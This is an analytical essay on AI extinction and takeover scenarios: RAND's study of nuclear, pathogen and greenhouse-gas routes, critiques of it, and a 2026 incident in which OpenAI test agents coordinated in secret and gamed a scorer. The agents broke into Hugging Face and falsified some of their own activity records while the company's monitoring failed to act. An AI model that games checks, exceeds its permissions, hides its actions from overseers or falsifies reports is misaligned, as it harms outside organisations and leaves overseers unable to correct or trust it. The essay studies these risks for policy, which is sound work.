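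A Lancet commission of several dozen experts seems to disagree with RAND about nuclear war. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports that the commission assessed 17 threats to health and found "extinction potential" this century in only two, nuclear conflict and the misuse of AI. The Lancet's editors call the likelihood of both low. The commission points to famine, which would affect every region, including those far from the fighting. This would be a catastrophe, but the article does not explain why nobody would find enough food. RAND's argument is more convincing on that question because RAND at least tried to work out what would happen to the survivors.

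### Pathogens

If a disease killed 99.99% of humanity, more than 800,000 people would still be alive. Vermeer's team thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. To leave only 3,000, a disease would have to kill all but about one person in 2.7 million.

The figure of 800,000 survivors is less reassuring than it sounds. It means one survivor in ten thousand, so a city of a million people would have about a hundred left, who would have to find food and one another. The RAND researchers acknowledge that such a small population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, and that the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived the initial catastrophe.

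Vermeer's team think someone probably could design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help it spread fast and far, so they don't rely on Walsh's point that deadly viruses spread badly. They argue instead that some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find them and kill them by other means.

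The AI would have to do this while the infrastructure it depends on was failing. Power stations and data centres need staff, and the researchers wrote that this infrastructure "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. The AI would also need human helpers or very capable robots for physical work from the beginning. The researchers couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

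### Heating the planet

Vermeer's team calculate that a few hundred megatons of certain industrial greenhouse gases, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for people. These gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team don't think an AI could kill everyone by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people would move to wherever they could still live, even to the poles.

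The geoengineering scenario came closest to refuting the RAND researchers' hypothesis. In passages that The Sociable quotes, they call it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but add that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". People could in principle run the same factories themselves.

An AI would have to organise the manufacturing, get round international monitoring, and hide its purpose and the effects of what it was doing. The comparison with plastic shows that industry could produce the quantity needed, but also that somebody would have to conceal an enormous industry. People would presumably notice the warming and look for its source before the planet became uninhabitable, although closing the factories wouldn't remove the gas already in the air.

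The researchers examined the three means separately and also considered an adversary who combines them. A disease wouldn't need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then hit the places where survivors had gathered. This makes the conclusions about each one alone somewhat less reassuring. Nuclear weapons can't reach eight billion scattered people, but they might reach a few surviving towns if the AI still had working systems to find the towns and launch the weapons.

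### The four abilities

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and that it would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people, so that some of them help and the rest don't notice in time.
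4. The ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

They think someone might plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The list is useful because it turns a general fear into abilities that people can look for, whether or not any current system has them.

The first item is strict, since Vermeer writes that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that catastrophic risk from AI requires no hostility or explicit intention to harm, but the two positions are compatible because the Sienickis also cover irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The takeover in *AI 2027* fits the RAND list if "objective" covers killing people because they are in the way. Critch and Tsimerman's story of solar panels covering the farmland doesn't fit, since nobody in it intends anyone's death. The RAND study doesn't rule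 that story out, because the researchers limit their claim about intention to the three means they examined.

A human group that wanted everyone dead could also supply the first item, the objective, so an AI working for the group would not need to form it by itself. The group could perhaps supply some of the second item too.

The fourth ability, surviving without human maintainers, is probably the hardest to acquire, and some optimists rely heavily on AI lacking it. One of the podcast guests in the study by Koçak and colleagues expected superintelligence to arrive before AI systems could sustain themselves. An AI that brought down civilisation would then die out too, and some people would outlive it. This is a good argument against an early attack, but a system could wait until it could sustain itself, as the AI does in Critch and Tsimerman's last story. The geoengineering scenario might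 not require the fourth ability. The Sociable's list of its minimum requirements includes manufacturing, concealment and the objective, but not survival without maintainers, perhaps because the gases would go on heating the planet after the factories had stopped.

### Neither confirmed nor refuted

Even if all three attempts had failed, they couldn't have confirmed the hypothesis, because it covers every scenario that anyone could describe. An engineer who shows that floods, earthquakes and sabotage wouldn't breach a dam hasn't shown that nothing could. But the RAND attempts didn't all fail. The team couldn't decide whether pathogens could cause extinction, and it found a physically possible way for the gases to do so.

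One complete scenario would refute the hypothesis, but the word "conclusively" makes this difficult. The scenario has to show that AI definitely is an extinction threat, so the hypothesis isn't refuted if there is serious doubt about any step. The same doubts would have counted against a team trying to prove that AI can *never* cause extinction. The researchers' wording is therefore part of the reason the hypothesis wasn't refuted. Vermeer's plainer summary is a better guide to what they found: killing everyone would be very hard for an AI, but "it is not absurd to say it could".

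RAND's strengths and weaknesses on the six questions from the dam example are almost the reverse of those in the published stories. RAND gives little detail about the AI system, leaves its motive aside, and provides no dated order of events. But it treats the fifth question, how the harm reaches its stated scale, more seriously than any of the stories do, and repeatedly considers whether anyone would survive. It also finds reasons why the last defences might hold, such as isolation and the AI's need for human maintenance. A writer who has already decided that everyone dies has less reason to look for these.

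### What Vermeer recommends

Vermeer doesn't think the uncertainty justifies shutting down AI development. He argues that a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about AI's benefits, and that they do care. This advice isn't based on the three scenarios, which include no estimate of those benefits. It is also too strong, since someone who valued the benefits highly might still accept a delay if the risk were large enough.

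His other recommendations, which have more to do with the study, are fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the chemicals that could heat the planet, and better surveillance for pandemics. Each measure makes one of the three means harder to use, whether the attacker is an AI, a government or a terrorist group, so a reader who thinks the idea of a hostile AI is silly could still support all of them.

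He also favours investment in AI safety research, even for people who reject the extinction argument, because the same work should reduce smaller and more certain harms. Since he recommends this spending even though his team failed to establish an extinction scenario, the study offers little support for spending nothing on precautions just because there is no conclusive scenario.

### Control first, extinction later

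The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, replied the following month with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objects first that a future AI would have no reason to limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. The Observatory argues that by choosing those three, the RAND team were trying to predict what something much cleverer than they are would do. This is the argument about unforeseeable means again, and it is a fair objection to drawing a general conclusion from RAND's three verdicts.

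The Observatory's better objection is that an AI could take control first and kill people later. Vermeer's team asked how an AI could kill everyone while they were still free to resist, but conquerors usually show enough strength to make people give up, and then decide what to do with them. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million. The Netherlands then surrendered. An AI might need even less force if it could manipulate the news and social media, or steal money and hire people. Once it had permanent control, it could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

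Rotterdam is a poor measure of how easily people surrender. German troops were already fighting their way through the country, so the Dutch weren't responding to the bombing alone. Britain fought on even though the Blitz killed more than 40,000 of its civilians. The occupation of the Netherlands ended after five years because armies elsewhere were still fighting, and an AI that wanted permanent control would have to ensure that no such armies remained. But the general point doesn't depend on Rotterdam. An AI that controlled the world's governments and factories could search for isolated communities for decades, and by then it might have robots to maintain its power stations. Finding those communities and keeping the power on were the two most important obstacles in the disease scenario.

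This criticism weakens the verdicts more than the list of four abilities. An AI would still need to persuade or deceive people and get hold of physical systems to gain control. Killing everyone afterwards would also require the objective of doing so and some way of managing without human workers. The Observatory has changed the order in which the AI would use these abilities and given it much more time to acquire the hardest one.

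The Observatory doesn't provide a worked example. "You could have done with a concrete example," one reader told it on LessWrong. Another accepted that nobody can reason like a superhuman mind but pointed out that a rogue AI would still have a limited set of tools, so the natural first step was to name a strategy that the RAND researchers had missed. A defender of the essay answered that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill the rest, as has happened in past genocides. That describes a method, but only for an AI that has already taken control. The essay calls its takeover account speculative and says that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it.

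This gap is common in writing about sudden loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* connects it to the usual remedies, which are to avoid building a superintelligence or to make sure it is aligned. People who focus on these remedies have less reason to work out what happens later. The paper's own diagram of such a disaster has only three stages: a superintelligent AI exists, it makes biological weapons and drones, and humanity dies out.

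The Observatory could have cited *AI 2027*, published two months before its reply, as a scenario in which AI takes control first, but it wouldn't have answered Vermeer's question about isolated communities. Nobody has yet written a scenario that describes a takeover in detail and then accounts for the last survivors as carefully as RAND did.

RAND has also studied loss of control separately. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) advises governments and developers to foster strong safety cultures and build security into systems from the start. The extinction study is therefore only part of RAND's view of the danger, and other RAND researchers already want people to prepare for loss of control, the route the Observatory emphasises.

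### Catastrophe needs fewer abilities

Vermeer's team studied whether AI could cause extinction. They set lesser catastrophes aside as too small for their purpose, but they assume AI would have the means to cause one. They call a nuclear war started by AI cataclysmic, and they calculate whether a disease would leave any survivors. A LessWrong reader of the Observatory's reply suggested asking sceptics roughly how many people an AI could kill at most. Someone who accepts the RAND reasoning might reject "everyone" as an answer, but would have trouble defending a small number.

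An AI wouldn't need all four abilities to kill a very large number of people. Deception alone would be enough if false technical data persuaded a government that it was under attack and the government launched its missiles. The AI would not have to aim for extinction, control the missiles or survive the war. The Observatory notes that the RAND report treats both deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, and denies only that the resulting nuclear winter would be likely to kill everyone. Existing safeguards still protect against such a war, so the scenario is a reason to keep them strong and doesn't show that the war is probable.

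A catastrophe on this scale could also happen without nuclear war or disease. In a scenario from RAND's centre on the geopolitics of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the mental work people do), AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. If those supplies failed for long enough, many people could die without the species being threatened.

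So the study does not support the claim that nobody can describe a catastrophe. On extinction, it leaves the narrower question of whether an AI could reach the last isolated communities and keep itself running while it did so. We learn very little from it about an existential catastrophe in which people survive. Benjamin Boudreaux, who spoke on the same RAND panel as Geist, counts a future in which people no longer do anything meaningful as an existential risk too. Under Vermeer's test, that future would count as a success for humanity because everyone in it is alive.

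## Which steps of these scenarios have been observed

The published scenarios end differently, but most rely on the same early steps. An AI system acts outside its instructions, works with other systems, breaks into computer networks and gets people to help it. Many also require AI that helps with a biological weapon, AI that does AI research, or machines that eventually no longer need people. In summer 2026, AI agents took some of these steps against real companies. Researchers have seen others only in experiments, and one has not been observed at all.

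### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and others used a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

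Much of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety group. In outline, they found this:

1. OpenAI had unintentionally set some agents tasks that were impossible. Many of these agents started looking for ways to cheat.
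2. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
3. Within four hours, as Greenblatt (2026) put it in a summary, they had a cheat that worked on every task. They wrongly inferred that the scoring program would check how they had got their answers, so they organised projects to fool it.
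4. One of these projects grew into the attack on Hugging Face, and about 700 agents took part.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level control of one group of servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked one other outside service. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

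Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most of the effort went into learning how the scorer worked, whereas Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents wanted the answers to the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. None of this suggests hostility to people, but the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

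The agents were also surprisingly well organised. One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group. Others worked on altering the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the records they evaluated, all on a small scale.

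### How the defences did

On the fourth question from the dam example, why each defence fails, the incident is more informative than most of the fiction. OpenAI had several chances to notice:

- **May.** An agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an internal team had seen some of this.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in a security test and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
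- **4–7 July.** Agents overloaded an internal system until it went down. OpenAI found that they had taken control of it, closed the gaps it knew about, and restarted the tests.
- **8 July.** Agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.
- **19 July.** OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, six days after the attack had ended. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on 16 July.

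Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warnings. OpenAI's explanation is that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack. It wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended at once.

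The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI limited the investigation to a narrow range of dates, which left out the events in May. The investigation also didn't cover the attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published version. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their editing, but they stand by their conclusions. The counts of agents and messages are probably close to right. The finding about motive is less certain because it depends on the agents' written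 reasoning, which may leave things out.

### Other companies and other models

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that it had set up incorrectly, the earliest in April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to log every such incident and have someone investigate what motives led to the worst ones and how training produced those motives.

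Repeated tests can measure how often a model misbehaves. Incidents can't be used for this because nobody counts the times when a model does not misbehave. In September the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results for an early version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside its instructions, through software that those targets relied on, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

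The newer model was therefore more than four times as likely to do this. This is evidence against Barnett and colleagues' view that models become more controllable with each generation, but it is only one comparison between two models, and the public doesn't get either of them without safeguards.

### Attacking a whole network

The Institute had already tested whether a model could take over a whole company network. In April 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a simulated network that an attacker needs 32 steps to control. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished. The Institute pointed out that the simulation had no active defenders and that setting off alarms carried no penalty. In May it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that recent models were ahead of its earlier trend.

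Hugging Face did have defenders, so the July attack partly answers the objection that simulations are too easy. It doesn't show that agents could hold a power grid or a water system against engineers who were trying to get it back. Amodei's warning about a takeover of the internet goes much further, and he gave it only 6 to 12 months, according to Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Breaking into 41 machines at a single company is evidence that agents can attack real networks, but only weak evidence for that forecast. (Franzen himself is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.)

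### Persuading people

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI called Sable has people working for it, and in *AI 2027* the American military believes what an AI tells it about China. No recorded incident comes close to either. The evidence that AI can persuade people this well comes from experiments. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

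The donations are the more telling result because people had to give up money, not just change an answer on a questionnaire. But a donor usually risks a small sum and has little reason to be suspicious. A general who hears that an enemy is about to attack has advisers, rival sources of information and a strong reason to check. We don't know how much of AI's advantage would remain under those conditions. The experiments are closer to scenarios that require much less, such as one employee handing over a password or a few freelancers never learning who is paying them.

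### Helping with biological work

People have already asked AI systems for help with dangerous biology. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked a request about a research proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. Anthropic acknowledged that such research can also lead to better vaccines, so the request doesn't prove that the person wanted a weapon. It also doesn't show whether Claude's help would have made any difference.

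Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with practical biology tasks in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with access to AI models or with only the internet. On the main outcome, 4 of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%).

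This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot could quickly turn anyone into a competent virologist, but with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody has published a comparable trial with the much stronger models of 2026. We also can't infer much from novices' results about trained biologists, who could get more out of a good answer.

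The results do fit Xing's comparison with Lego, since knowing what to do is only part of the work. In Formosa Deportiva's *Your AI doomsday questions answered*, a journalist named Aisha argues that inventing deadly germs was never the obstacle for attackers. Her example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that sprayed botulism and anthrax around Tokyo and failed to kill large numbers of people.

Grace Huckins, who reports on AI for MIT Technology Review, draws the opposite conclusion from the same cult, Aum Shinrikyo. In Halk TV's *Yapay zekâ gerçekten hepimizi mahvedebilir mi?*, a Turkish translation of her answers to readers, she asks what the cult would have done with a tool that could produce something deadlier than Ebola and more contagious than measles. She adds that defenders have to prepare for every possible weapon, while attackers need only one that works.

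The two journalists are talking about different obstacles. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so the cult had to get it to each victim. It failed to do that, but it also failed to obtain a deadly strain, which weakens Aisha's example. Keim and colleagues (2001), in *Molecular Investigation of the Aum Shinrikyo Anthrax Release in Kameido, Japan*, matched the anthrax that the cult released in 1993 to a weakened vaccine strain, which could not have caused mass casualties however well the cult had sprayed it. A contagious disease would not have to be delivered to each victim, but somebody would first have to make it, and Huckins assumes that the tool would solve this problem. Hong and colleagues' trial comes closest to testing her assumption, and the AI models of mid-2025 didn't pass it.

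All this concerns people misusing AI. To carry out such an attack without human direction, an AI system would also need laboratory robots or people willing to do the work. ABC News noted that even RAND's outline has humans in charge of the attack from start to finish.

### Doing AI research

AI systems already help build their successors. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the increase is more believable than the exact percentage.

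Agents did less well in an outside test. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave them questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two projects is a tiny sample, but the results suggest that AI is currently better at carrying out experiments than at judging which conclusions they support.

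Scenarios with a rapid takeover require a further step. In *AI 2027*, AI systems improve themselves so fast that people lose track of what the systems are doing. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* rightly calls such self-improvement a research goal, not an inevitability. But OpenAI and Anthropic are openly pursuing that goal, so this step could happen without anything going wrong.

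### Managing without people

Nobody has seen an AI system keep itself running without human support, the last of the four abilities on RAND's list. The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's computers, which depend on power stations, chip factories and repair crews. Another journalist in the Formosa Deportiva piece, Blake, was asked whether AI could sustain itself after wiping us out. He answered that it might someday control enough robots and factories, then admitted that he didn't know and suggested science fiction as the better guide.

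According to Enikos' *Θα μας «σκοτώσει» η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη;*, New York Times journalists told readers that agents still need a command from a person and that people can switch them off like any other program. That is true, but somebody has to know there is a reason to switch them off. OpenAI could have ended the July attack at any time but didn't, because it hadn't noticed the attack.

Axios also cited the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large group of experts, which concluded that today's systems can't cause a loss of control. The report came out in February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. That conclusion still looks right if losing control means people can no longer stop a system at all. OpenAI lost control of its agents only in the weaker sense that for several days it didn't know what they were doing.

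### From the observed steps to the scenarios

The table compares what people have observed with what the takeover scenarios require.

| Step | Where people have seen it | What the scenarios still need |
|---|---|---|
| Acting outside instructions | In the world | Aims that last beyond a single task |
| Coordinating with other systems | In the world | Coordination that survives attempts to stop it |
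| Breaking into real networks | In the world | Lasting control of well-defended power, water or military systems |
| Persuading people | In experiments | Success with officials who have advisers and reasons for doubt |
| Helping with biological work | In tests, with no clear benefit to novices | A working weapon, and hands to make and release it |
| Doing AI research | In the world, under supervision | Research that runs ahead of human understanding |
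| Managing without people | Nowhere | Machines that supply their own power, chips and repairs |

People who worry about AI catastrophe can say that the first three rows used to be conjecture. When Dubber and Lazar imagined a cyberweapon escaping during development, there was no public case of agents getting out of a test and attacking a company together. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue resembles the scene in *AI 2027* where a company learns that its model is misbehaving and keeps using it, although OpenAI's staff had far less evidence. Cotra, writing on her blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last one we get. The falsified records are one reason to take that possibility seriously, because a more capable group of agents might leave less evidence.

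One sceptic, Aisha, argues that the agents were only following OpenAI's instruction to pass a test, and she warns against attributing intentions to them. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

Both descriptions are partly right. OpenAI had given the agents the aim of scoring well, but not permission to attack another company to do so. The incident therefore supports the theory that Huckins calls the most common, in which AI harms people because they are in the way of some goal, not because it hates them. It is very weak evidence that models secretly hold long-term aims of their own, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. A commenter on Cotra's post offered the simpler explanation that the agents were trying very hard to finish a task, and that hiding information sometimes helps with that.

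Another reply is that the companies contained these incidents. The damage was limited, but in OpenAI's case this was partly luck, because the agents' runs ended before anyone there knew about the attack.

Sceptics can also point out that the tests were badly isolated, which engineers can fix. Anthropic's mistakes in setting up its tests fit this explanation, but OpenAI's experience fits it less well, because its engineers had closed the known gaps only days before the agents found a new one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI says its monitoring of public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, monitoring internal tests at least as closely as products may be part of the solution.

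The sceptics' remaining point is that all of this is very far from mass harm, and the incidents provide almost no evidence against it. Nobody died, and the agents did not touch power or water supplies and were not trying to hurt anyone. The hardest questions for the scenarios were how an attack would kill very large numbers of people and how it would reach the last survivors, and we know no more about either than we did in June.

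How much an observed step should change someone's estimate of a scenario depends on how likely they thought that step was. If a scenario requires several steps and one has now happened, their estimate for the whole scenario should rise by a factor of 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance they had given that step once the earlier ones had occurred. Someone who had given each of the steps in the table's first three rows an 80% chance should roughly double their estimate, because 1/0.8³ is about 1.95. Someone who had given each of them 10% should multiply it by a thousand, though the result may still be small if the remaining steps are unlikely enough. This calculation treats each step as fully observed, but the table shows that the scenarios need stronger versions of all three than have been observed.

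This helps explain a disagreement between Huckins and her colleague Will Douglas Heaven in MIT Technology Review's *Could AI really kill us all?* (2026). They accept much the same facts. Heaven thinks an attack on critical infrastructure by a swarm of agents no longer seems as far-fetched as it once did, and Huckins expects AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals to kill people before long. Both also think it unlikely that AI will kill everyone. But Heaven says flatly that it won't, because the stories in which it does have no connection with what the technology can do or where it is heading. Huckins takes the pessimists' worst prediction more seriously because she has noticed that their predictions about AI's abilities and misbehaviour have been uncomfortably accurate in recent years.

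Heaven's claim about present systems is well supported, since no one has described how they could kill everybody. His claim about where the technology is heading is harder to defend after a year in which agents did several things that had previously happened only in stories. Huckins's inference also has a weakness. The pessimists were right about behavior that companies can observe in tests, such as cheating and hacking, but this is only modest evidence that they are right about how a much more capable system would treat us.

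## How much to spend on a danger that cannot be spelled out

People who agree on every fact about the Hugging Face attack can still disagree about how much to spend on precautions, because that also depends on what the money would achieve and how people treat odds that nobody can measure. Whether the lack of a concrete scenario is a reason to spend little or nothing depends on what a scenario contributes to a spending decision and whether anything else could contribute the same thing.

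### What a scenario contributes

A good scenario gives the person with the money three things.

- **A probability.** Multiplying the chances of the steps gives the probability of one route to disaster, which is a minimum for the danger as a whole.
- **A target for the money.** An engineer who knows that the dam would fail in a storm will pay for a larger spillway. If she knows only that "the dam is dangerous", she might pay for guards at the gate.
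- **A sign of when to stop.** Once a survey finds that the spillway can handle the biggest possible storm, the town can stop paying. A fund against AI catastrophe in general has no such point, and the people who run it have little reason to look for one.

All three have substitutes, though some are poor. Past events of a similar kind can suggest a rough probability. Precautions can target abilities that many scenarios share, such as the four on RAND's list. The sign of when to stop is the hardest to replace, and perhaps the best we can do is to fund work for a fixed term and require someone to decide at the end whether to continue. Spending is less efficient without a scenario, which is a reason to spend less and to choose precautions that are useful in many situations. It would be a reason to spend nothing only if the substitutes were worthless.

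### An invented example

The simplest rule for such decisions is *expected value*, the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. By this rule, a precaution is worth buying if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, its probability is *p*, and a government is considering two purchases.

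Preparation costs 2 and cuts the probability of the catastrophe, *p*, by a tenth. It therefore prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × *p* × 1,000, or 100*p*, which is more than it costs if *p* is above 2%.

**Monitoring** costs 0.5 and prevents nothing by itself. If the catastrophe is coming, monitoring gives a timely warning half the time, and the government can then spend 20 on a response that halves the loss. Each timely warning saves 500 − 20 = 480, so the expected saving is 240*p*. But monitoring also raises a false alarm in 5% of the cases without danger, and the government then spends 20 for nothing. This adds an expected cost of 0.05 × 20 × (1 − *p*), or 1 − *p*. Monitoring therefore pays if

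240*p* > 0.5 + (1 − *p*),

which is true when *p* is above about 0.6%.

If the warning has only a one-in-ten chance of coming in time, the expected saving falls to 48*p*, and monitoring is worth its cost only if *p* is above about 3%. The table shows the expected net gain from each purchase.

| Probability of catastrophe | Preparation | Monitoring, timely warning half the time | Monitoring, timely warning one time in ten |
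|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −1.5 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| 1% | −1.0 | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| 3% | +1.0 | +5.7 | about 0 |
| 10% | +8.0 | +22.6 | +3.4 |

Monitoring is therefore good value only if its warnings are usable. In this example, it is worth its cost at a lower level of risk than preparation is, provided the warning comes in time in more than about 15% of cases. A warning that nobody acts on is worth nothing, so the alert that OpenAI's staff set aside on 27 June counts as no warning in this calculation, even though the monitoring tool worked. False alarms also matter, because here they cost about twice as much as the monitoring itself.

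A restriction costs much more. Suppose a ban costs 100, mostly in lost benefits, and halves the probability of catastrophe. It prevents an expected loss of 500*p*, so it is worth its cost only if *p* is above 20%. At these prices, someone who thinks the risk is 5% should fund preparation and monitoring but reject the ban.

The thresholds depend on how large the loss is compared with the cost of the precautions. If the catastrophe cost 10,000 units instead of 1,000, preparation would be worth its cost when the probability of catastrophe was above 0.2%, monitoring with good warning above 0.06%, and the ban above 2%. So people who agree about the probability can still disagree about the ban because they value the losses differently.

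### Can anyone supply the probability?

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and *superforecasters* (people with a strong record of predicting events) spent months trying to persuade one another about threats to humanity. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. In the example with a loss of 1,000, the budget would depend on which group's estimate is used, because neither purchase is worth buying at 0.38%, while both are at 3% if the warning is good.

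Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not use either number. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government has to be able to justify its decisions to the people who bear the costs. A forecaster can justify a probability in three ways, and they think all three fail for extinction by AI.

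1. **From past events.** An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The group of similar cases is called a *reference class*. Narayanan and Kapoor say that extinction by AI has no useful one, because nothing in the past resembles losing control of a superintelligence.
2. **From theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency. The risk from AI depends on technology and politics, for which there is no comparable theory.
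3. **From the forecaster's judgment.** This leaves a personal guess, which other people might trust if the forecaster has a good record.

They also argue that a good forecasting record wouldn't help. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. Another does too, but never gives a probability below 1%, so she badly exaggerates one-in-a-million risks. They calculate that with a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure that the better forecaster came out ahead.

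That number is so large partly because their two forecasters answer different questions, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. If both answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough. If all those questions were about events with less than a 1% chance, about a thousand would be enough. So we could test whether someone overestimates the chance of rare events, but only using other rare events, such as bank failures or earthquakes. We still wouldn't know whether skill at forecasting those carries over to superintelligence, which is why their complaint about reference classes matters more than their calculation.

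Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published estimates are probably too high. They argue that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both biases are plausible, but neither shows how much too high the estimates are.

Hickman, who disclosed working at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for this kind of event can still be useful for policy. A commenter on the original essay raised a more specific problem. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how they know whether a restriction would raise or lower it.

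Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure. For an asteroid, we can estimate the risk if nobody does anything, and then how much trying to deflect it would reduce that risk. For AI there is no such baseline, because companies already work to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. I think this is the best objection to using p(doom) in a budget. In the invented example, the assumption that preparation cuts the risk by a tenth affects the result just as much as the probability does, but people argue about it far less.

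Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act. They recommend rejecting restrictions on AI development and choosing policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. A government doesn't need a precise probability to decide on a cheap measure. It only needs to know whether the risk is above a threshold, which may be low.

### Reference classes instead of a scenario

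In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff tried to do what Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible. Freitas-Groff collected groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to, and asked how often each had ended in extinction. This method doesn't require a scenario, just as an insurer doesn't need to know how a particular driver will crash.

| Reference class | Average estimate for 50 years | A reason for doubt |
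|---|---|---|
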